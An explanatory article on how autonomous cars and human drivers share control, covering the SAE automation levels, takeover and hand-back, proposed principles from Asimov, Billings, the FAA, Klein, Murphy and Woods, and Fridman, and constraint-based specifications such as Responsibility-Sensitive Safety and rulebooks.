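# Principles for autonomous machines that work with a human operator, and how to specify them for a car

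## How a person and a machine divide the driving

An autonomous machine selects its actions based on what it senses, without a person choosing each one. A car with adaptive cruise control is autonomous in a limited way. The driver sets a speed, and the car then brakes and accelerates based on the gap it measures to the vehicle in front. More autonomous cars also steer, change lanes, or complete whole trips with nobody in the driver's seat.

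Many of these machines work with an operator, a person who shares the task and can direct the machine. In a car, the operator is usually the driver but can also be a remote assistant. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the reference vocabulary of a global engineers' association, describes a driverless car that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed. The taxonomy lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term and does not define "operator", using narrower names for each kind of user instead.

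Designers can guide such a machine with safety constraints or with principles. A safety constraint forbids certain actions or states, whatever else is at stake. For example, a constraint might prevent a driving feature from switching on outside the conditions its maker designed it for, however tired the driver is or urgent the trip. A principle is a general guide for ranking or weighing the machine's options, and it has to be applied to each situation. For example, the principle "Leave the driver in charge unless the danger clearly calls for stepping in" doesn't specify how much danger is enough, at what speed, or with what sort of driver.

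### One car on the motorway

Driving involves several jobs, and SAE International calls the real-time ones the dynamic driving task. This includes steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights and horn. It doesn't include deciding where to go or when to leave. Merat and Louw, two transport researchers at the University of Leeds, argue that designers have historically given some of the work of driving to the machine to relieve people of monotony.

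Suppose a driver steers and works the pedals while joining a motorway, then switches on a feature that keeps the car centred in its lane and holds its distance to the traffic ahead. The driver now supervises, which means monitoring the feature, correcting it when it does something inappropriate, and doing any driving it doesn't handle. If the car fails to keep its gap to the vehicle ahead in a bend, the driver has to notice and brake without waiting for an alert, because the feature isn't guaranteed to give one.

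In *Considering human/machine interactions*, their safety guidance for autonomous vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf observe that people are poorly equipped for continuous monitoring, and they question whether the average driver can stay vigilant while a system does most of the driving. They also describe a side effect of road testing, where safety drivers ride along to catch errors. Engineers fix the errors these drivers report, so those that remain tend to be the hardest for people to catch.

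On the same stretch of road, the driver may keep both hands on the wheel while the lane-centring system turns it. This is shared control, in which person and machine act on the same controls at the same time. If the driver eases left to give a lorry more room and the system steers back towards the middle of the lane, the car follows their combined effect. A driver can supervise without touching anything, because supervision is a matter of attention and responsibility rather than of whose forces reach the wheels. Shared control can help the driver, or driver and system can end up working against each other. Bloomfield and colleagues mention both possibilities when they describe driver and car handing control to each other or wrestling it away.

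In traded control, the person and the machine take turns driving. A few miles on, traffic slows to a crawl, and the driver switches on a traffic jam feature that does all of the driving. The driver need not watch the road until the car reaches a crash scene that the feature cannot handle. The feature then alerts the driver, who takes the wheel and steers around the wreckage.

One of SAE International's examples shows how close shared and traded control can be. A feature is controlling a car's steering and speed, but a faulty brake caliper makes the car pull slightly to the left when braking. The driver can correct the steering while the feature keeps running, which is shared control, or switch the feature off and drive alone, which trades control back.

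In the journey so far, the driver decided when the turns began, and the car decided when it could no longer continue. A designer can give the machine a larger part in deciding who drives. *Mediator system and functional requirements*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, describes a system that estimates how long the driver and the automation will each stay fit to drive, predicts fatigue and distraction, and then decides which of them is fitter to drive.

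### The levels of driving automation

SAE International sorts these arrangements into six levels, which regulators and manufacturers now use as shorthand. A level applies to the feature running at a given moment. The car on the motorway was therefore at Level 0 on the slip road, Level 2 with lane-centring and distance-keeping, Level 3 in the jam, and Level 0 again around the crash.

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road | Who must respond when something fails |
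|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving, though it may warn or brake briefly in an emergency | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving under defined conditions | Car | A person who stays ready to drive |
| 4 | Does all the driving under defined conditions | Car | Car |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Car | Car |

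The table describes who is supposed to watch and respond. A driver who ignores the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for how a person and a machine share the driving, and it is easy to get wrong because the two can look much alike from the driver's seat. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the NewlyPossible website, explains that you are driving at Level 2 and below, but not at Level 3 and above. Bloomfield and colleagues cite truck drivers whose attention lapsed when they used Level 2 features as though they were Level 3. SAE International rewrote its short descriptions of the levels in the newest edition of *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), perhaps to make the boundary clearer. Level 2 is now "driver support" that needs continual supervision,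 and Level 3 is "automated driving" that needs a person after an alert or an evident malfunction. SAE also warns that these descriptions are not the definitions.

At Level 3, the car watches the road, but the person must be "receptive", which SAE International defines as able to turn their attention reliably to an alert. SAE compares this to hearing a telephone ring, which people can do without listening for it. The car must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. Some Level 3 cars can also pull over by themselves in favourable places, such as beside a clear shoulder, but Level 3 does not require this. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026) sets general requirements for Level 3 "motorway chauffeur" systems.

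A Level 4 car is guaranteed to handle its own failures within its set conditions, and anyone aboard is a passenger. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation ...* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's cars as the everyday example and explains why Level 5, which removes the set conditions, is so hard to reach. Questions about sharing the work with a driver matter most at lower levels. The concepts in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), a report on human performance in automated driving, apply to Levels 1 to 3, where a person has to be engaged or ready, and can also be used at any level where a driver can resume manual control.

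### Taking control and giving it back

A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions, including roads, speeds and weather, that its makers designed it for. One feature might cover only slow traffic on motorways in fair weather, another a single neighbourhood by day. The limits are not always sharp. In one SAE International example, a Level 3 feature needs visible lane lines but carries on through a short stretch where they have faded, using its map and the vehicle ahead. When the lines later vanish for longer, the car alerts the driver.

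Hand-back is the machine returning control to the driver. The driver can start it because they want to drive, or the car can start it because it is about to meet conditions it cannot handle. When the car starts it, the alert to the driver is called a takeover request, or a "request to intervene" in SAE International's terminology.

A takeover request is a request for the driver to resume driving, so it starts a hand-back. A takeover is the opposite event, in which the machine takes control from the driver. Newcomers can easily confuse the two, and much of the research on driving adds to the confusion by using "take-over" to mean the driver taking control. Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, write about "human take-over" whether the driver responds to an alert or acts unprompted.

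The level of automation also determines whether the user can insist on taking control. From Level 1 to Level 3, SAE International has the system disengage immediately when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, the system may delay, so the user no longer has the final say. The system can have good reason to delay if, for example, a passenger grabs the wheel while the car is driving itself at speed.

When neither the driver nor the automated system can continue the trip, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop in a safe place. The March 2022 version of *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, listed typical causes: mechanical breakdown, failure of the automated system, departure from the operational design domain, or a driver who does not respond to a request to resume driving. If a Level 3 driver never responds,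 however, a separate function of the vehicle may bring it to a controlled stop in its path, and SAE International calls that a failure mitigation strategy.

The "safe place" in that definition can mean several things. SAE International allows for a stop in the current lane, a move out of traffic, or a return to the depot, depending on what has failed and where. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) specifies tests for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. A car standing still in a live motorway lane is stable and stopped, but the remaining risk depends on the traffic coming up behind it. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has called the term ambiguous.

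### A driver at 50 mph

The levels deal mostly with a person who chooses to give the driving to a car. The harder case is a car that takes over from a person. Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over ...*, imagines a person driving along a multi-lane highway at 50 mph in a car that could intervene. Three sensors constantly measure the distance to the vehicle in front, the car's position within its lane, and its speed.

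At that speed the car covers about 22 metres every second. Say the gap ahead is shrinking and the car has drifted towards the edge of its lane. The driver may have fallen asleep, or may be about to overtake because a space has opened in the next lane. All three sensors could give the same readings in both cases, because none of them observes the driver.

Narayanan separates two problems. The sensor technology problem is to determine which combinations of distance, lane position and speed mean that the car should act to prevent an accident or make it less severe. The ethical problem is to decide when taking over is morally acceptable, given that it overrides a person who has the right to drive their own car. Even if a car could calculate the odds of a collision perfectly, its designers would still have to choose the odds at which it may override the driver.

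The SAE levels offer little help with that choice. Automatic emergency braking already acts without the driver's permission, but SAE International does not count it as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. At every level with sustained automation, a person decides whether to engage the system. A car that took control unasked and kept driving after the first hazard had passed would fit neither description. This is hardly a failing of the taxonomy, since SAE designed it to describe roles and states that it is not a safety standard.

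The example leaves three questions open. The first is when the car may take control. With a low threshold it will interrupt competent drivers, and with a high one it will act too late for the driver who is asleep. The second is when the car must give control back. Narayanan wants the car to offer it once that is morally justified, out of respect for the driver's autonomy, even if the driver does not then take it. The third is what the car owes the driver in between, when the driver may be alert, alarmed, and unsure why the car has just moved.

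## The principles that have been proposed

The three questions about the driver at 50 mph came up with other machines before they came up with cars. Novelists, aviation researchers and roboticists have all written lists of principles for machines that work with people. Each list addresses a different kind of failure, and the lists differ on who should have the final say.

### Asimov's laws of robotics

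Isaac Asimov set out three laws of robotics in science fiction stories of the 1940s, later collected in *I, Robot*. A robot must not harm a person, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people's orders, except those that would break the first law. It must protect itself, as long as this doesn't conflict with the other two laws.

In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), the systems engineer David Woods argues that Asimov used his laws of robotics as a literary device and didn't intend engineers to follow them to the letter. Asimov's plots come from situations where the laws fail, usually because the robot lacks the social and moral intelligence to apply them.

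These laws soon fail when applied to a car. Suppose the driver pulls out to overtake at 50 mph. Overtaking always carries some risk, and the first law sets no threshold below which the robot need not intervene. A car that followed the law literally would keep taking control, and the driver could not overrule it, because obedience ranks below preventing harm. If braking would protect the driver but endanger a motorcyclist behind, the first law forbids both braking and not braking. The second law doesn't distinguish between people, so a hitchhiker's order would count as much as the driver's.

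Woods and Robin Murphy, an expert on rescue robots at Texas A&M University, raised practical objections to Asimov's laws in 2009, including that robots could not reliably recognise people, read their intentions or understand open-ended speech. The objection about speech is much weaker now. Their most important objection, that the laws make the robot responsible for safety, still applies. In law a robot is a product, so its owner or manufacturer is responsible for what it does. Other researchers have looked for a measurable goal to replace the laws, such as empowerment, which is roughly an agent's capacity to affect its surroundings.

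### Billings and the pilot in command

By 1991, highly automated airliners with two pilots instead of three had been flying for ten years, and accident rates were steady or falling. But Billings (1991) pointed out in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* that some accidents now seemed to come from the way crews and automation interacted.

In accidents at Detroit and Dallas, the device that should have warned the crew of wrong take-off settings did not work. Apparently neither crew had checked the settings themselves, perhaps because the device was usually reliable. At Bangalore, an Airbus A320's automation worked as designed, but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. The US airlines' trade association complained in 1989 that there was no scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between pilot and machine.

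Billings proposed one, building on guidelines that Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had published about a decade earlier. It starts from the premise that the pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight, and most of the rest follows step by step:

1. A person who is responsible for the flight must be in command of it.
2. To command effectively, the person must take an active part.
3. To take an active part, the person needs information about the flight.
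4. Automation can fail, so the person must also be able to monitor the automation.
5. Monitoring works only if the automation is predictable.
6. People fail too, so the automation must monitor the person.
7. Neither can monitor the other without knowing what the other is trying to do.

In the fifth step, predictability helps the operator notice faults. Pilots have a mental picture of what the automation normally does, and they notice a fault when it behaves differently. If a car sometimes slows for a bend and sometimes doesn't, its driver has no such picture and can't tell a failure to slow from normal behaviour.

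The sixth step is easiest when the person does something obviously odd. At least twice, crews had closed the fuel valves on both engines of a twin-engined aircraft, which a computer could flag as almost certainly a mistake. Inaction is much harder to interpret, because a pilot who has decided to do nothing looks the same as one who has failed to act. The same problem arises in Narayanan's car when the driver drifts towards the edge of the lane. Knowing the driver's intent would help, and a flashing indicator conveys some of it.

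Billings argued that a person should stay in command because people can cope with failures no designer foresaw, such as the engine failure that crippled a United Airlines DC-10 over Iowa in 1989, and computers might never match this flexibility. This argument rests partly on a prediction about technology that looks less certain now than it did in 1991. The argument from responsibility doesn't depend on that prediction. As long as the law holds the pilot responsible, the pilot needs the authority to act.

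### From guidelines to requirements

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) turned much of this reasoning into requirements for its own systems, chiefly those used in air traffic control. *Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016) describes this as a change from guidelines to standards. In such documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the 2003 edition, cites Billings for many of its rules. The rule on command reads "Automated systems shall prevent the removal of the user from the command role." Other "shall" rules require that users have an active role through meaningful tasks, whatever the level of automation, and that automated systems behave predictably. The rule against a machine vetoing its user's actions is only a "should", with an exception for when the user has too little time to decide.

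A requirement written with "shall" obliges the designer to do something but doesn't give a tester a way to check that it was done. The FAA chapter explains the purpose of predictability but doesn't set a measure of it. It does require a trial with representative users in a realistic setting before a system goes into service, which could at least catch behaviour that surprises people.

The command rule may not last. Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021), in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, drafted a new automation chapter for the FAA without an equivalent rule. They also softened the rules on predictability and active involvement from "shall" to "should", and left the rule on knowing each other's intent for future guidance on teamwork between people and automation.

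Their draft still protects the user's power to intervene, saying that users should be able to delegate functions and take them back, and that critical functions "shall" have an override. Cardosi and colleagues list every change but give no reason for dropping the command rule, so it's hard to know whether they disagreed with it or thought the other rules covered it. A catalogue entry lists the 2016 edition of the FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard (HFDS)* as active and most current.

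### The machine as a team member

A pilot in command of an aircraft can fail to understand what it is doing. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue that many systems of people and machines work only because the people make up for machines that communicate too little. When such a system fails, investigators tend to blame human error.

Their remedy is to build in two qualities from the start. Observability means people can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability means they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to. A driver who feels the car braking for no visible reason needs observability to find out why and directability to stop the braking.

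In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein, Woods and three colleagues looked at how people manage to work together, and asked how far machines could do the same. They identified four requirements for joint activity:

- **A basic compact.** The participants agree, often without saying so, to work towards shared goals and to signal if they are dropping out.
- **Mutual predictability.** Each can foresee what the others will do well enough to plan around it.
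- **Mutual directability.** Each can change what the others are doing as conditions and priorities change.
- **Common ground.** They share the relevant knowledge and assumptions, and repair misunderstandings when they notice them.

Klein and colleagues illustrate the compact with an example from traffic. A driver rushing someone to hospital may have good reason to break traffic rules, and turns on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving. By the same standard, a car that stops steering without alerting the driver breaks the compact.

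Common ground can be hard to maintain even when everyone sees the same display. During an army exercise, the researchers watched a commander phone a staff member to check that he had seen an important change on a shared display. The commander couldn't see from the display who had noticed the change. Similarly, a car can't detect whether the driver has noticed a dashboard icon unless it also monitors the driver.

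The word "mutual" is the main difference from Billings, who puts the human operator in command, whereas members of a team direct each other. Under this principle, a car could redirect its driver as well as be redirected.

Klein and colleagues turned the requirements into ten challenges for designers, and about half bear directly on driving. One is that the more a machine adapts to its operator, the harder it may be for the operator to predict, and the less willing the operator may be to adapt in return. Another is for the machine to make its status and intentions obvious. Even experienced pilots sometimes wondered what their flight management computers were doing, why, and what they would do next. The machine must also be able to recognize people's status and intentions.

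The challenge of managing attention has the clearest lesson for cars. When ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, the autopilot can compensate without alerting the crew. They may learn of the problem only when the autopilot can no longer correct for it, and then they take over late and unprepared. A lane-centring system that steers against a soft tyre without alerting the driver could cause the same surprise. The usual fix is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues found that such alarms tend to go off too early or too late. Too many signals also take up the operator's time and effort, which is why the last challenge is to limit the time and effort that coordination requires.

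They did not think any machine that existed or was foreseeable at the time could enter fully into the compact that people make with each other. At best, it might join a team as a young child or a novice does. Later machines are far more capable, but Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that greater intelligence makes collaborative skill more necessary. This seems right for cars, since a driver rarely needs to coordinate with cruise control but must coordinate much more with a car that changes lanes on its own.

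### Responsibility for deploying a robot

Murphy and Woods wrote their own three laws of responsible robotics in 2009 as a deliberate parallel to Asimov's. In paraphrase:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it, taken as one system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
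3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can also transfer control smoothly to others and that this is consistent with the first two laws.

The first law applies to people because, after an accident, investigators and courts treat the robot as a device and look for whoever built it badly, instructed it wrongly or failed to stop it. Manufacturers often blame human error, even when the machine was running by itself. Murphy and Woods wanted developers to accept responsibility beforehand. They suggested that developers imagine what a group of experts would write, after an accident, about the robot's safety and the developers' professionalism.

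Murphy and Woods took some of their examples from driving. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to cross the United States in a self-steering car without getting all the necessary permissions, and was stopped in Kansas. Murphy and Woods saw this as an example of roboticists' habit of asking for forgiveness rather than permission. They also objected to developers who call a failure unpredictable. Developers know that signals get lost, even if they can't foresee every loss, so a robot should have a safe response ready.

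The third law, the most complicated, requires a robot to protect itself without preventing the right person from taking control. In Ohio State University's account, Woods gives the example of a robot that should not drive off a ledge unless a person needs it to. For a car, designers must work out in advance which situations call for a change of control and how the change will happen. More autonomy therefore creates more coordination to design, much as Johnson and Vera later argued.

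### Seven principles for sharing a car

Fridman (2018), in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, brought these concerns to cars when much of the industry was trying to remove the driver. Fridman, then a researcher at MIT, disputed the popular assumptions that driving is easy, that people are bad at it, and that people and automation don't work well together. Fridman thought the SAE levels were too vague to guide design and replaced them with a choice between shared autonomy and full autonomy.

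A fully autonomous car needs exceptional perception and planning because it has to handle the rarest cases alone. With shared autonomy, perception and planning need only be good, but the car must be exceptional at sensing, communicating with and adapting to its driver. Fridman set out seven principles for shared autonomy and tried them in a prototype car. Some govern how the car behaves towards the driver, while others concern only how engineers build it.

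| Principle | What it asks for | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared autonomy | Keep the driver in the loop, with driver and car jointly aware enough to stay in control | Behaviour |
| Learn from data | Improve every component continually, using data from unusual cases | Engineering |
| Human sensing | Detect where the driver looks, mental load, activity and body position | Behaviour |
| Shared perception-control | Interpret the road in order to tell the driver what the system can and cannot do | Behaviour |
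| Deep personalization | Adapt every aspect of the car to its experience with one driver | Behaviour |
| Imperfect by design | Communicate the system's limits instead of concentrating on removing them | Behaviour |
| System-level experience | Optimise the whole system for both safety and enjoyment | Engineering |

The division isn't exact. The principle of shared autonomy also tells engineers to solve the interaction with the driver perfectly and the driving imperfectly, which is advice about where to put their effort. Human sensing counts as behaviour here because the car monitors its driver, as Billings wanted automation to monitor pilots.

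Deep personalization is the most original of Fridman's seven principles and the hardest to reconcile with the earlier lists. Fridman wants each car to become unlike any other, starting from the first drive. But Billings required automation to behave consistently so that people could recognise a fault, and Klein and colleagues warned that adaptation can make a machine less predictable. Fridman acknowledges that cars are conventionally kept alike to help people form correct expectations. For example, a car that has learned to follow other cars closely because its owner does could alarm anyone who borrows it.

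The seven principles are now partly outdated, though they still apply to the many cars that need a driver. Fridman thought that managing a person's trust and attention would be far easier than solving driving perfectly, and called it "far from a close case". Waymo's cars now drive without anyone at the wheel in the conditions set for them, so removing the driver has proved more practical than his view suggests, at least in some places.

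### Newer lists

Recent work has mostly kept the older ideas and made them more specific. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), which covers fields such as healthcare and assistive robotics, keeps the person as team leader. It discusses how to blend the person's control with the machine's and how the machine can infer what the person wants.

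*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes shared control as recognising when to intervene and when to defer, given the situation and the person's state. It also defines each level of automation by the set of actions the automation may control. This definition is a useful step towards testability, because an engineer can check whether the set includes a given action, such as lane changing.

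The newest list comes from research on partly automated cars. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) starts from the idea of meaningful human control, which requires more than having a person nominally in the loop. The paper draws three guidelines from its evaluation of drivers' behaviour and perceptions: the driver should be able to intervene effortlessly, the automation should communicate its intent through touch, sight and sound, and authority should be allocated clearly. The first two closely resemble directability and observability, and the older lists differ most on the third.

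| List | Made for | Who is responsible for safety | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | Fictional robots | The robot | Any person, unless someone would come to harm |
| Billings | Airliners | The pilot | The pilot, barring compelling reasons |
| FAA, 2003 | Air traffic systems | The user | The user, unless there is no time to decide |
| Klein and colleagues | Teams of people and machines | Not specified | Each can redirect the other |
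| Murphy and Woods | Robots in general | Those who build and deploy the robot | Depends on people's roles and the situation |
| Fridman | Cars with a driver | The driver | Control shifts both ways with estimated risk |

### Is the operator always in command?

Billings and the FAA's 2003 chapter put the operator in command. Murphy and Woods reject the assumption that every message from a person to a robot is an order from a superior. In their scheme, a robot might ignore a hacker completely, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. This does not settle the grounds on which a robot may refuse a legitimate operator.

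The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Billings tells designers not to block a pilot's override "without truly compelling reasons", which implies that such reasons might exist. The FAA makes its exception for decisions that leave the user no time. Murphy and Woods likewise accept that a pilot may be unable to override envelope protection, the software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits, when the situation requires very fast reactions.

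The principles differ more clearly in particular cases, such as when an alert driver swerves across a solid line to avoid a child. Billings would favour a soft limit, which resists the driver but gives way to a determined push. In support, the report cites a crew that banked a wide-body airliner by 50 degrees to avoid a collision, and pilots who exceeded the legal load limits and nearly always recovered the aircraft, though with damage. A hard limit would have made the load-limit manoeuvres impossible. These cases show that an override can save lives, but they don't show how often a hard limit would have saved lives instead.

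Putting the operator in command achieves little if the driver is asleep. Billings's automation would detect the problem and raise the alarm, but the seven steps don't cover what it may do if nobody responds. Under Murphy and Woods's principles, a sleeping person isn't filling the driver's role, so control should pass to another agent. But Murphy and Woods don't say how sure the car must be that the driver is asleep.

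When a passenger grabs the wheel, the principle "The operator is in command" doesn't help until the car has identified the operator. A principle based on roles raises the question of who the operator is from the start, although the car may still get the answer wrong.

The role-based view therefore covers more cases, including the one where an alert and responsible driver should be in command. Its weakness is that designers define the roles, so a manufacturer could deny the driver the final say and still blame the driver for a crash. Billings guards against this by tying authority to responsibility and by requiring designers to prove that the automation won't fail before they let it bypass people.

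The SAE levels fit this reasoning fairly well, since the user loses the final say only at Levels 4 and 5, where the car handles its own failures. Fridman's scheme fits less well, because control moves with the estimated risk while responsibility stays with the driver. If authority and responsibility belong together, the maker of a car that takes control from the driver at 50 mph should be responsible for what the car does until the driver has control again.

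## How a principle differs from a safety rule

A safety constraint rules out some of the machine's options, and a principle ranks the rest. Both can apply to the same part of driving, such as how closely to follow another car.

### Removing options and ranking them

Suppose a driver is closing on the car ahead, and the machine has a set A of five options: do nothing, sound a warning, brake gently, brake hard, or take over the driving. A safety constraint limits the machine to a permitted subset of A, called C. If the constraint is "Never brake hard with a vehicle close behind" and a lorry is close behind, C contains every option except braking hard.

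A principle ranks the members of C. "Leave the driver in charge unless the danger clearly calls for stepping in" ranks a warning above a takeover when the danger is slight, and a takeover above a warning when a crash is about to happen. The machine then takes the highest-ranked option. The constraint alone can't choose among the four options, but without it the principle might have picked hard braking.

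Constraints are easy to combine because an option has to pass all of them. Each new constraint can remove options from C but never add any, so enough constraints can leave C empty. A complete ranking of any list of options, by contrast, always has a best option or several tied for best. But two principles can rank the same options differently, and designers then need a way to resolve the conflict.

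A tester can check a safety rule by looking at what the machine did, but to check a principle, the tester also needs to know what else the machine could have done and why those options ranked lower.

The line between a principle and a safety rule isn't sharp. A safety rule in effect ranks options too, but only into two groups, with everything permitted above everything forbidden. And a principle becomes a safety rule when a designer adds a threshold, such as "Take over only if the chance of a collision exceeds 90%". The threshold makes the principle easy to check, but the machine then treats an 89% chance of a collision the same as no chance.

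### A following distance, worked out in full

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents the best-known set of constraints for automated driving. The model, from the driving-technology company Mobileye, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when your actions could harm others.

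RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop neighbouring cars from steering into it.

The simplest RSS constraint is a minimum gap to the car ahead. It assumes a reasonable worst case, in which the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may even be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes less hard than the car ahead. The gap is safe if the two still don't touch. In simplified notation, the minimum is:

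d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the car ahead | To be calculated |
| v | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s (about 67 mph) |
| u | Speed of the car ahead | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Strongest acceleration of the rear car while it is responding | 2 m/s² |
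| b | Weakest braking of the rear car once it has responded | 4 m/s² |
| B | Strongest braking of the car ahead | 8 m/s² |

The calculation has four steps:

1. During the response time, the rear car travels 30 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 15.25 metres and speeds up to 31 m/s.
2. It then brakes to a stop, which takes 31² / (2 × 4) = 120.1 metres.
3. Meanwhile, the car ahead stops in 30² / (2 × 8) = 56.25 metres.
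4. The gap has to cover the difference, which is 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 = 79.1 metres.

If the formula gives a negative number, the safe gap is zero.

When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops, it must stay stopped while the danger lasts.

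Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead. Before any collision, the gap must become unsafe. If the rear car responds properly from that moment, the definition of the safe gap guarantees that it stops in time or returns to a safe gap. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again.

The proof assumes that the car ahead brakes no harder than B, here 8 m/s². If that car runs into a stationary lorry, it stops much faster, and the guarantee no longer holds. Designers could raise B to be safer, but with an unlimited B the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example would grow to 135 metres. Stronger braking by the rear car shortens the gap. With b at 6 m/s² instead of 4, and B still at 8, 39 metres is enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values,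 which determine what drivers may assume about each other.

When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each one and applies the lowest. This works only because of the definitions RSS uses. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, the car could have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### What the formula leaves open

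Now suppose a person is driving the rear car, 60 metres behind the car ahead. This is a two-second gap, but RSS classes it as dangerous, and its proper response is to brake at 4 m/s² or harder. The formula has no term for who is driving, so it can't determine whether the machine should warn the driver, apply the brakes and leave the steering to the driver, or take over completely. It also doesn't account for the possibility that the driver is about to change lanes.

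A designer could treat the short gap as a forbidden state, which the machine has to end however it came about. The car would then brake firmly whenever a driver left a two-second gap at this speed. Or the designer could forbid only the machine from driving that close, and let drivers do so. Both rules are safety constraints that use the same formula, but the first leads to constant interventions and the second to none. Asimov's first law has the same difficulty, because it forbids letting harm happen as well as causing it.

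It's also unclear whose response time to use. A person usually responds more slowly than a machine, and increasing the response time from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds raises the minimum gap from 79 to 127 metres. A gap of 100 metres is therefore safe if the machine is driving but dangerous if the person is. If the machine took over for this reason, it would take over from a great many competent drivers.

Researchers have found other gaps. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can blame a driver for departing from the proper response even when doing so helps someone. In *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview published by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the engineer Chris Gerdes points out that RSS has no explicit plan for a collision that the car can't avoid, though the car will still do something,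 whether or not anybody designed that response.

RSS is still used, often as one check among several. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) builds on the way RSS sorts scenarios into safe and dangerous. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS as a secondary reference for deciding who caused a crash. The paper's main reference is a model that adjusts how hard it brakes according to the risk, because drivers do too.

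### Rulebooks

A rulebook is a specification that falls between a constraint and a principle. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, where they worked. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. The rulebook ranks the rules by importance.

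The scores matter most when the car can't comply. If a speed-limit rule scores 0 for staying under the limit and 1 for going over, a car that has to speed gets the same score however far over the limit it goes. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent over the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car still brakes as hard as it can when it's too late to stop.

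One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a more important one. For example, if a car is too close to an obstacle to stop and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line, it crosses, because the rule against collisions ranks higher. Censi and colleagues use "*no* concept of infeasibility", so the car always has a least bad option, even when all its options are terrible.

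A rulebook's ranking of its rules can be incomplete. Suppose an obstacle partly blocks the lane, and the car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane line to give it more room. A rulebook that ranks getting past the obstacle first rules out stopping. To choose between the other two options, someone must still decide whether keeping to the lane matters more than keeping clear of obstacles. Censi and colleagues consider this incompleteness a strength, because regulators can fix the priorities they care about and leave the rest to manufacturers.

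In another of their examples, both of the car's paths end in a collision, one with an obstacle in its own lane and the other with an oncoming vehicle. They split the rule against collisions in two and rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. But under this ranking, avoiding a small collision that is the car's fault also matters more than avoiding a terrible one that isn't, unless a rule about injuries ranks higher.

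Strict ranking is awkward for takeovers for the same reason. Suppose a rulebook contains "Keep a safe gap" and "Don't take control from an alert driver". If the gap rule ranks higher, the car takes over when the gap is one metre short, but if the driver rule ranks higher, the car does nothing even when a crash is seconds away. A designer can avoid this by splitting the gap rule into one rule for severe violations and another for mild ones, and ranking the driver rule between them. With enough splits, the rulebook starts to resemble a principle that weighs danger against the driver's freedom.

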